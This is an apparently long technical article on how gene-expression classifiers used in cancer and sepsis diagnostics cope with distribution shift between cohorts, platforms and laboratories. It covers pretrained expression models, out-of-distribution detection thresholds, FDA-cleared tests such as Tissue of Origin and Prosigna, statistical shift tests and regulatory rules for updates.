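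A method called k-top scoring pairs builds a classifier from such rules. For every pair of genes, A and B, it compares how often A is more active than B in each class. If this happens in 90% of lung tumours and 15% of colon tumours, the pair's score is the difference, 0.75. The method keeps the k highest-scoring pairs and combines their votes. Each vote ignores the size of the difference in activity, so a pair that includes *ERBB2* gives the same vote whether *ERBB2* is twenty times as active as its partner or barely more active.

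In *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes*, Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested multiclassPairs, a version of the pair method for more than two classes, to see how much technical differences hurt other models. They trained breast-cancer classifiers on TCGA's sequencing data and applied them to METABRIC's microarray data and to a small cohort of preserved samples. The pair method performed about as well as the others but was never the best.

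The other models' predictions on transformed METABRIC data closely matched the cohort's published PAM50 calls, so an ordinary classifier can still work after a change of platform. Disagreements were more common for tumours that did not fit clearly into one subtype.

### Pathway scores

A pathway score summarises a group of genes that work together, for example by averaging their expression. If a new platform adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 50 genes, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14, but an error common to all 50 does not shrink. Averaging can also hide a disease signal that is strong in two of the genes and absent from the rest. Some software standardises pathway scores across the cohort, so a patient's score depends on the other patients in it.

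In the sepsis study by Shukla and colleagues, pathway scores brought the coverage of the prediction sets much closer to the target than single genes did, but hardly improved the ranking of patients. For survival after surgery for lung adenocarcinoma, *Selection Instability and External Performance of Transcriptomic Models* compares gene and pathway models with a clinical model in four outside cohorts. No gene or pathway model had a lower prediction error than the clinical model in all four. One pathway model looked better in the MD Anderson cohort and another, built from five principal components of the pathways, looked better in a Japanese cohort, but both had mixed results elsewhere.

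### Training on several cohorts

Training on more than one cohort can weaken a shortcut. If a gene predicts cancer at one hospital only because that hospital let its cancer samples wait, the gene will be less useful once the training data include hospitals with other habits. Methods that look for invariant features make this explicit. They search for features φ(x) for which

P(y | φ(x)) is the same in every training cohort.

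In this invented example, the numbers are each gene's effect on the predicted score in three cohorts.

| | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gene B | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

A developer with only cohort 1 would prefer gene B, but with all three cohorts, gene A is clearly the safer choice. If all three hospitals had let their cancer samples wait, though, gene B would have looked as stable as gene A. The rule can also discard a useful gene whose effect really differs between groups of patients, as the effect of the B-cell genes did between two arthritis drugs.

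Developers may also want to include difficult cases in their training sets. Ellrott and colleagues compared equally large training sets containing typical tumours, atypical tumours or a mixture of both. Models trained on the mixture agreed best with METABRIC's published subtypes.

Domain adaptation also uses profiles from the new cohort, but not their labels. A common form trains a network to make two kinds of profile indistinguishable inside it. A second network tries to tell from the embedding whether a profile is old or new, and the main network minimises

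(error in predicting the label) − λ × (error in telling old from new).

The main network therefore gains when the second one fails. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the origin of the samples.

Matching the embeddings of training and new patients can cause large errors under label shift. Suppose half of the training patients responded to a drug but only 20% of the new patients will. If the two sets of embeddings match perfectly, the model predicts response for the same share of patients in both. A model that was perfect on the training data would then predict response for half of the new patients, so at least 30% of its predictions for them would be wrong. Matching embeddings can't correct for concept shift either.

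### Simpler models did not generalise better

A common rule of thumb in genomics is that a model with few genes should transfer better, because it has less room to fit the peculiarities of one data set. Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) tested this in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, using lasso models to predict from gene expression whether a tumour or cell line had a mutation in a given cancer gene. The lasso's penalty sets the weights of most genes to zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer genes in the model.

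For each cancer gene, the researchers fitted models with many penalty strengths and chose two using held-out samples from the training collection. The "best" model performed best on those samples. The "smallest good" model had the strongest penalty among the models whose performance was within one standard error of the best. The best models typically used around 100 genes and the smallest good ones around 10. The researchers then compared the two on data from outside that collection.

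| Training data | Test data | Best model ahead | Smallest good model ahead | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cell lines | Tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| Other cancer types | One left-out cancer type | 135 | 130 | 26 |

The first two rows count cancer genes, and the third counts pairs of a cancer gene and a cancer type. None of the three comparisons showed a significant difference in performance. Results for neural networks were similar. Networks with only one or two neurons in the first hidden layer transferred worst, and those with 10 to 100 tended to transfer well.

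Crawford and colleagues recommend choosing the model that performs best on held-out data. Held-out accuracy can still rank models usefully even if, as noted earlier, it overestimates how well they all perform in use. The result may not extend to training data with a strong batch shortcut, because the model that relies most on the shortcut may score highest on held-out data. It also concerns mutations, which are defined the same way in every cohort. A small model still has practical advantages because it is cheaper to measure and easier to check.

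### Pretrained expression models

Most clinical cohorts are too small to teach a model how genes normally vary together, so developers try to teach it this by pretraining on larger datasets. Geneformer and scGPT learned from millions of single-cell profiles without medical labels, and BulkFormer did the same with bulk profiles. In a typical training task, the network predicts readings that have been hidden from it. A developer then uses the network's embeddings as input for a small model trained on the labelled patients.

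Pretrained models have so far not worked well for clinical predictions. *GeneICL* (Bohl, Theus et al., 2026) compared several of them on 27 classification tasks, such as predicting treatment response. The average AUROC was 0.613 with scGPT and 0.683 with BulkFormer, compared with 0.735 for an elastic net, a linear model trained directly on the gene-expression values. Each task used the same cohort for training and testing, which is easier than making predictions for a new laboratory or platform.

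COMPASS is a model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy. Its developers pretrained it on more than 10,000 TCGA tumours, then tuned it on 15 cohorts of treated patients. *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* (Liang, Chhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested COMPASS and four other models of bulk gene expression on three cohorts that had not been used to develop any of them.

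| Model | Approach | AUROC in the new cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| IKCScore | Fixed set of genes | 0.52–0.89 |
| TNBC-ICI | Fixed set of genes for one kind of breast cancer | 0.48–0.52 |
| IRNet | Network based on known pathways | 0.32–0.75 |
| COMPASS | Pretrained on TCGA | 0.31–0.55 |

Values near 0.3 are worse than guessing, though in a small cohort this may be due to chance. No model was best in all three cohorts. The fifth model, NetBio, scored a perfect 1.00 in one of them, but Liang and colleagues attribute that score to overfitting. NetBio also has to be retrained on each new cohort, which requires patients whose response is already known, whereas COMPASS and IRNet can score a single new patient.

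Liang and colleagues suggest that tuning cannot fully adapt COMPASS to cohorts whose immune cells or tumours differ from TCGA's. Concept shift is another possible cause, because the cohorts differed in cancer type and treatment. IRNet, for example, performed better for patients on anti-PD-L1 drugs than for those on anti-PD-1 drugs.

### PRTS and the new cohort

A different kind of pretrained model learns how to solve prediction tasks. Given a table of labelled patients and new patients, it predicts the new patients' labels without further training, which is called in-context learning. TabPFN does this for tables of any kind, and GeneICL does it for gene expression.

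In November, Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026) published PRTS, the largest such model for expression data, in *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*. It has 220 million parameters and was trained on 6 million artificial tasks built from 581,503 public RNA sequencing profiles. The tasks presented the readings in 19 formats, including imitations of microarray data, and a quarter of them contained a deliberate difficulty such as a confounder or a covariate shift. PRTS receives a random code for each gene instead of its name, so the same model can read whatever genes a platform measures.

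The researchers tested PRTS on 175 tasks from 174 held-out cohorts, 134 measured with microarrays and 40 with RNA sequencing. They scored each task by a rank correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are two classes. PRTS averaged 0.376, and the strongest competitor, TabPFN v3.5, averaged 0.363. The next table shows where this narrow lead came from and adds tasks from TCGA, for which the researchers could choose whether the new patients' hospitals also appeared among the labelled patients.

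| New patients from | Tasks | Lead of PRTS over TabPFN v3.5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The same cohort | 113 | 0.018 (0.005 to 0.029) |
| Another cohort | 62 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.022) |
| TCGA, familiar hospitals | 34 | 0.018 (0.008 to 0.029) |
| TCGA, new hospitals | 34 | 0.007 (−0.007 to 0.021) |

PRTS has a clear lead only when the new patients come from a familiar cohort or hospital. Across cohorts it scored 0.341, which would be an AUROC of 0.67 for a two-class task. Its score there differed by only 0.001 from that of an ordinary regression that penalises large weights. Wang and colleagues say that the shift between cohorts remains unsolved. They don't report separate results for pairs of cohorts from different platforms, so the loss from a platform change alone is unknown.

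In an earlier version of the study, PRTS was well ahead across cohorts, by 0.033 over TabPFN and 0.050 over the regression. This lead came from a mistake in preparing the competitors' data. For these tasks, the researchers standardise each cohort on its own samples, which gives every gene a variance of 1. They had selected the 2,000 genes with the highest variance for most of the competitors after this step, so the selection was arbitrary. When they selected the genes before standardising, the lead disappeared.

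The same study tested BulkFormer on these cohorts. A penalised regression averaged 0.204 over the 175 tasks with BulkFormer's embeddings as input and 0.351 with the expression values of 2,000 genes. On the two-class tasks, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.76. Neither this study nor the one by Bohl and colleagues tested Geneformer.

More labelled data helped PRTS. Adding 20 labelled patients from the new cohort raised its cross-cohort score from 0.341 to 0.389. In a separate test without labels from the new cohort, using several public cohorts of the same disease instead of one raised the score by 0.035. TabPFN and a penalised regression did about as well as PRTS when given the same cohorts, so the data seem to have mattered more than the model.

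PRTS also needs a group of new samples. Each new cohort is standardised on its own patients, so a prediction can change with the mix of patients in the group, as it does with ComBat. A hospital with a single new profile could not prepare it the way these cross-cohort tests did.

### Correction can hide an unfamiliar sample

All of these methods are meant to make new samples resemble old ones, which also stops a detector from flagging them. Suppose a hospital sends a batch with no technical shift, in which a share p of the tumours belongs to an unseen type. This type's expression of one gene is d standard deviations above that of the known tumours. The batch average for that gene is then p·d above the training average. Subtracting this difference leaves the unseen tumours only (1 − p)·d above the training average and moves the known tumours p·d below it. Correcting the spread as well divides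 both distances by √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With d = 6, the unseen tumours end up at these distances from the training average, in standard deviations:

| Share of unseen type in the batch | Before correction | After correcting the average | After correcting average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

When half the tumours in a batch are of a type not seen in training, the known and unseen types end up equally far from the training average, on opposite sides, and both look ordinary. A specialist clinic that sees mainly one rare cancer would be most affected.

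Other methods can also hide evidence that a sample is out of distribution. After quantile normalisation, a degraded sample has exactly the same distribution of readings as a good one, so checking that distribution can't reveal the degradation. A classifier with three gene pairs can produce only eight patterns of votes, so an unseen tumour must produce one of them. Domain adaptation deliberately removes the information that separates new samples from old, so a detector that uses the same embedding can't recover it. In single-cell data, Theunissen and colleagues did not find that integration made new cell types harder to detect, but their integration was imperfect.

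A laboratory can run its detector on the data both before and after correction, so that correction doesn't erase the warning that a sample is unusual. A sample that looks unusual only before correction is ambiguous, because the correction may have removed a harmless technical shift or hidden a new kind of tumour.

Measuring some of the same samples in both laboratories helps to separate differences in measurement from differences in the mix of tumours. Because the shared samples come from the same tumours, any average difference between the laboratories' results comes from the measurement. If the laboratory estimates the correction from these samples and applies it to new patients, an unseen tumour keeps its full distance of 6, and the laboratory can correct even a single new profile.

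## Thresholds, flagged samples and monitoring in clinical use

A laboratory that uses a detector has to choose a threshold, decide what to do with samples that score above it, and notice when its patients or measurements change.

### How many flags are right

In the earlier example of 1,000 samples, a detector catches 19 of the 20 that are OOD (95%). If it also flags 6.5% of the other 980, it adds about 64 false alarms, so only 19 of the 83 flagged samples (23%) are OOD. The 917 samples that pass are much safer than the original 1,000 because only one of them is OOD.

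In general, the share of flags that are right is

π·t / [π·t + (1 − π)·f],

where π is the share of samples that are OOD, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of in-distribution samples that it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results in clinics with different patients:

| OOD samples per 1,000 | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
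|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 65 | 7% |
| 20 | 19 | 64 | 23% |
| 100 | 95 | 59 | 62% |

A laboratory rarely knows π, but it can estimate it from the share r of samples that the detector flags:

π = (r − f) / (t − f).

If the detector flags 10% of a new hospital's samples, the estimated share of OOD samples is 0.035/0.885, or 4%. This estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. If the new hospital's handling has raised f from 6.5% to 8%, the same 10% of flags gives an estimate of only 2.3%.

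### Weighing a wrong diagnosis against a delay

Let D be the cost of delaying a result and W the cost of acting on a wrong one. If a flag always causes the delay and always prevents the harm, the laboratory should flag a sample when

q·W > D,

where q is the probability that the prediction is harmfully wrong. If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a delay, that means flagging every sample with q above 5%.

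Detectors give scores instead of such probabilities, so in practice a laboratory compares thresholds on past samples. The next table compares thresholds for an invented detector and 1,000 samples, 20 of them OOD. It counts each flag as one delay and each missed OOD sample as a wrong diagnosis. The last three columns give the total harm, measured in delays.

| Threshold | OOD caught | Others flagged | Cost if W = 5 | Cost if W = 20 | Cost if W = 200 |
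|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 56 | 116 | 836 |
| Middle | 95% | 6.5% | 88 | 103 | 283 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 217 | 220 | 256 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 47 flags and catches three more OOD samples, so the change is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis is at least 16 times as bad as a delay. In a clinic with only 5 OOD samples per 1,000, a wrong diagnosis would have to be 61 times as bad. The table overstates the harm of missing an OOD sample, because the classifier can still give a useful answer for one. For example, the label "melanoma" was useful for some purposes in the 40 acral melanomas.

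How much a delay matters also depends on the test. A Tumor Origin result usually takes 10 to 14 days, and patients whose tumour has no known origin often live less than a year, so a second run takes up a noticeable part of their remaining time. TriVerity takes about half an hour, but even that delay can matter in suspected sepsis.

### What to do with a flagged sample

Repeating the assay is often the simplest response if enough tissue or RNA remains. It helps when a one-off fault, such as a badly prepared array, caused the flag. Suppose half of the 64 false alarms had such a cause and the other half came from harmless but lasting features of the tissue. On a second run, the detector would again flag the 32 samples with lasting features, about 2 of the other 32 and, we assume, all 19 OOD samples. OOD samples would then make up 19 of the 53 samples flagged twice (36%), up from 23% after the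 first run. If the RNA has degraded, the laboratory needs a new piece of tissue, because a second run on the same RNA would have the same problem.

If the tumour type may be missing from the classifier's training data, a different kind of test is more useful than a second expression classifier trained on the same tumour types, which would probably fail in the same way. DNA sequencing can sometimes identify the tumour, because certain mutations are almost enough on their own to identify a cancer. For example, a fusion of the genes *BRD4* and *NUTM1* marks a rare and aggressive cancer called NUT carcinoma. Tempus extracts DNA and RNA from the same sample, so its laboratory can often sequence the DNA without another biopsy.

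A pathologist can re-examine the tissue, stain it for particular proteins and consider diagnoses that the classifier doesn't cover. If the classifier was trained on the tumor's type, its ranked list may help, since the right subtype was often among the top three when the Tumor Origin test's first choice was wrong. If the type was not in the training data, every entry on the list is wrong, so the pathologist needs to know that the detector flagged the sample.

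The laboratory can also report no result, which is easier to accept when the doctor has other evidence to use. Without a Prosigna score, for instance, an oncologist can still estimate the risk of recurrence from the tumour's size and grade and the number of affected lymph nodes. The laboratory should explain why it reported no result, so that the doctor knows what to do next.

### How tests in use handle unfamiliar samples

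US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summaries give failure rates for several expression tests. One is the frozen-tissue version of Pathwork's Tissue of Origin Test (2008 summary, hosted by Innolitics), which scores each of 15 tumour types out of 100. A score of 30 or more indicates the likely origin, and the result is indeterminate if no type reaches 30.

Pathwork tried the test on 143 tumours of types that the test did not cover. The company chose mainly cancers that often spread and are hard to diagnose, so a clinic might well submit tumours like these.

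| | Tumours | Indeterminate | Named a covered type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered types | 545 | 24 (4.4%) | 521 (487 right, 34 wrong) |
| Types not covered | 143 | 21 (15%) | 122 (all wrong) |

As an OOD detector, the "indeterminate" rule catches 15% of samples from unknown types and wrongly flags 4.4% of samples from known types. In the clinic with 20 OOD samples per 1,000, it would catch about three of them and raise 43 false alarms. The test had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for each of the 15 types it covered, but that figure only measures how well it separates those types from each other.

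Most of the wrong labels were for related cancers or neighbouring organs. The test labelled 43 of 49 endometrial cancers as ovarian and all four small cell lung cancers as non-small cell. In the lung cases the organ was correct, but doctors treat the two diseases differently.

Innolitics' *Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test Kit-FFPE* reproduces the 2010 summary for a version of the test that accepts preserved tissue. This version has no indeterminate result. The highest score indicates the likely origin, with a warning that Pathwork had not established the test's performance for top scores below 20. The test gave a result for 82 of 101 tumours from types it did not cover, and named a covered type each time. It named ovarian cancer for 40 of them, including all nine mesotheliomas, which usually arise in the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

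The FDA cleared both versions. It addressed unknown tumour types with a statement in the labelling that results cannot distinguish types in the database from types outside it. The statement is accurate, but doctors must rely on other evidence to suspect an unknown type.

The next table compares the tests' limits and failures. The Prosigna figures come from the FDA's 2013 summary in Innolitics' *Prosigna Breast Cancer Prognostic Gene Signature Assay*.

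| Test | Minimum tumour content and RNA | Samples without a result | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue of Origin, frozen | 60%, 1,000 ng | 14 of 206 failed quality control | Indeterminate if no score reaches 30 |
| Tissue of Origin, preserved | 60%, 30 ng | 15 of 177 | Always names a covered type |
| Prosigna | 50%, 125 ng | Five failed RNA extractions, from 43 tumours sent to three sites | No such category |
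| Tumor Origin | 20%, 50 ng | 1% indeterminate, after quality control | Indeterminate if no subtype reaches 35% |

Published accuracy figures usually exclude samples that fail quality control. In the frozen-tissue study that compared four laboratories, the test was right for 91% of the samples that passed quality control (175 of 192), but for only 85% of all the samples the laboratories started with (175 of 206).

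Four of Prosigna's five failed extractions came from tumours of 15 mm² or less. Every sample that met the tissue and RNA limits gave a valid result. The software also checks the signal from eight control genes. Like other quality checks, this one does not show whether a tumour is of a familiar type.

Prosigna instead relies on restricting who takes the test. The 2013 clearance covers women past menopause with hormone receptor-positive invasive breast cancer and at most three affected lymph nodes, and a pathologist must already have made the diagnosis. These restrictions keep out many OOD samples before anyone extracts RNA. They don't help with a test like Tumor Origin, which is meant to find a diagnosis the doctor does not have.

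The 35% rule of the Tumor Origin test removes few errors. Accuracy was 91.1% for all held-out samples and 91.7% for those that passed the rule, so more than nine in ten of the wrong predictions also passed. All of these samples belonged to the 68 known subtypes. The developers also applied the classifier to TCGA tumours, but they excluded those with no equivalent among the 68, so the TCGA results do not show how often the rule catches an unknown type. They acknowledge that such tumours will occur and leave it to the ordering physician to weigh the prediction against the other evidence.

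### Comparing groups of samples

Three kinds of test, which compare a set of new profiles with a set of old ones, are used to look for shifts too small to detect in a single sample.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a measure of similarity between two profiles, commonly

k(x, y) = exp[−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)],

which is 1 for identical profiles and near 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

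MMD² = (average k between old samples) + (average k between new samples) − 2 × (average k between old and new samples).

If the average similarity is 0.60 among the old samples, 0.62 among the new ones and 0.50 between the groups, MMD² is 0.22. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution. To test whether 0.22 could be due to chance, software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes the statistic. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a moderate shift and a very large one can have the same p-value.

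A classifier test trains a model to tell old profiles from new ones and measures its accuracy on samples kept out of training. If the two groups are equally large and nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 0.5. With m held-out samples, the test statistic is

z = (accuracy − 0.5) / √(0.25/m),

and a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the laboratory needs about 37 held-out samples if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.70, about 150 if it is 0.60 and about 620 if it is 0.55. It also needs samples to train the classifier. With thousands of genes and only a few dozen training samples, the classifier may miss a real shift.

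Cross-matching, the method behind scXMatch, pairs up similar samples and counts the mixed pairs, which contain one old and one new sample. With n old and m new samples and no shift, the expected number of mixed pairs is

E = n·m / (n + m − 1).

Möller and colleagues measure the size of the shift by R = 1 − a/E, where a is the observed number of mixed pairs and E is the number expected without a shift. They set R to zero if a exceeds E. In the earlier example, with 100 cells in each group and 10 mixed pairs, E is 50.3 and R is 0.80. The method needs no shuffling because the exact distribution of a without a shift is known.

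The distribution also shows that the test can detect little when the groups are very small. With ten old and ten new profiles, two mixed pairs give a p-value of 0.07, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if there are no mixed pairs. With 100 profiles in each group, about 40 or fewer mixed pairs are significant.

False alarms were rare in the single-cell data. When Möller and colleagues compared subsets of the same cell population, 2 of 156 tests were significant at the 5% level. They also tried the method on about 350 immune cells described by their shape and movement. Treated and untreated cells differed significantly when all 31 measurements were compared together (p = 0.005), but not when the comparison used only the eight available from a single still image (p = 0.13). A laboratory could likewise miss a shift if it compared only some of the genes it measures.

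Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina to simulate how many images are needed to detect different shifts. For images much worse than any in the original data, the classifier test needed about 100 training and 50 test images from each group, while an MMD test with a learned similarity measure needed about 200 test images. A change in the patients' sex was much harder to detect. Even with 30,000 training images, the classifier test found it only 79% of the time.

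All three tests assume that the samples are independent. Thirty tumours processed on the same day share that day's conditions, so a significant result may reflect a problem on that day instead of a lasting change. A new mix of cancer types will also trigger the tests unless the laboratory compares samples of the same cancer type.

### Why a significant shift may be harmless

With enough samples, a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a gene's average reading rises by 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 old and 100 new samples, the rise is 0.35 times its standard error, which is too small to detect. With 10,000 in each group, it is 3.5 times its standard error, although each patient's profile has changed no more than before and the model's predictions may hardly change.

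In the retinal simulation, a classifier of diabetic eye disease was 94% accurate for women and 93% for men. A shift towards either sex would therefore have done little harm, even if the test for shift gave a highly significant result. Ethnicity mattered more, since the classifier found between 50% and 79% of serious cases, depending on the ethnic group.

The Tissue of Origin Test showed a similar pattern with preserved tissue. Three laboratories measured pieces of the same 60 tumours. Their gene readings correlated at only 0.59 to 0.68, but their similarity scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.93. The score correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because most of the 15 scores for a tumour are near zero in every laboratory, but the laboratories still named the same tissue about 89% of the time.

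Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one, and group tests on profiles cannot detect a pure concept shift. In single-cell data, the largest measured shift was not the one that harmed annotation most. A significant test result is therefore a reason to check the model's accuracy, but accuracy still needs checking when the result is not significant.

### Monitoring a test over time

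Comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses is the most direct check on accuracy. The Tumor Origin test was 91.2% accurate on held-out samples from before the developers finalized the model and 90.8% accurate on samples that the laboratory sequenced afterwards, a difference well within chance variation. It was 84.3% accurate on the TCGA tumours, which other laboratories had processed. A laboratory would need about 125 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 91% to 84%.

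For tumours of unknown origin, those cases may never arrive. The developers of the Tumor Origin test used mutations as an indirect check. Among tumours of known type, they found 158 links between a subtype and mutations in a particular gene. They found 150 of these links again in tumours of unknown origin, grouped by predicted subtype. This is independent evidence because the classifier had no access to mutation data, but the standard was lenient. A link counted as found again if the mutation was at all more common in the predicted subtype than elsewhere, which could be true even if many individual predictions were wrong.

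Counting flags is cheaper and faster. With the detector from the start of this section, a laboratory that receives 100 samples a month should expect about 8 flags, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An alarm set at 17 flags, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely go off by chance. If a new reagent raised the false alarm rate to 20%, the count would rise to about 22 and usually trigger the alarm in the first month. If the share of OOD tumours rose from 2% to 5%, the count would rise only to about 11, and the laboratory could take many months to notice.

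Control samples help separate a change in measurement from a change in patients, because the laboratory measures the same RNA each time. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Memorandum* for MammaPrint describes four such controls. MammaPrint gives each tumour an index from −1 to +1, with high risk at or below zero. Repeated measurements of one high-risk control had a standard deviation of 0.04, so the average of 12 measurements has a standard error of about 0.012. A drift of 0.04 would therefore be easy to detect, although it would change the risk group only for tumours within 0.04 of the cut-off. MammaPrint already marks single results between −0.07 and +0.07 as borderline.

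Controls eventually have to be replaced. In Prosigna's studies, stored RNA remained stable for about nine months. A laboratory should measure the old control and its replacement side by side for a while, or it may mistake the change of control for drift.

### Updates and regulation

Makers of expression tests usually enter the US market through a 510(k) clearance, by showing that a test is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Later changes can require another clearance, even if the prediction formula stays the same. Agendia needed one to use a new scanner model, and the software to read its files, with its MammaPrint test. The company scanned the same arrays on old and new machines, and the risk groups matched for 338 of 339 results on one new scanner and all 280 on the other. The FDA cleared only the machines whose serial numbers it listed.

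A change in laboratory chemistry can require the same step. Innolitics' *Tissue of Origin Test Kit FFPE* describes a 2012 clearance for using less RNA and adding ethanol during purification. Pathwork processed 43 tumours both ways, and 42 gave the same result. With so few tumours, the true agreement could be as low as 88%.

Tempus also used shared samples when it changed its sequencing method, but on a larger scale. It measured more than 500 samples with both the old and new versions to align the readings.

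A US law passed in December 2022 lets a test's maker ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the test. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. TriVerity's clearance in January 2025 included no such plan, and Innolitics describes the test's two classifiers as fixed, meaning that they do not learn from new patients. A retrained version would therefore probably need a new clearance.

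In the European Union, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation requires makers to keep collecting evidence of a test's performance after it goes on sale. If an independent body has certified the test, the maker needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

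Under these rules, the maker chooses a shift test and decides how large a shift is acceptable. Many American laboratories also run expression tests they developed themselves. In March 2025 a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have phased in medical-device requirements for such tests, so it is largely up to each laboratory whether to look for distribution shift.
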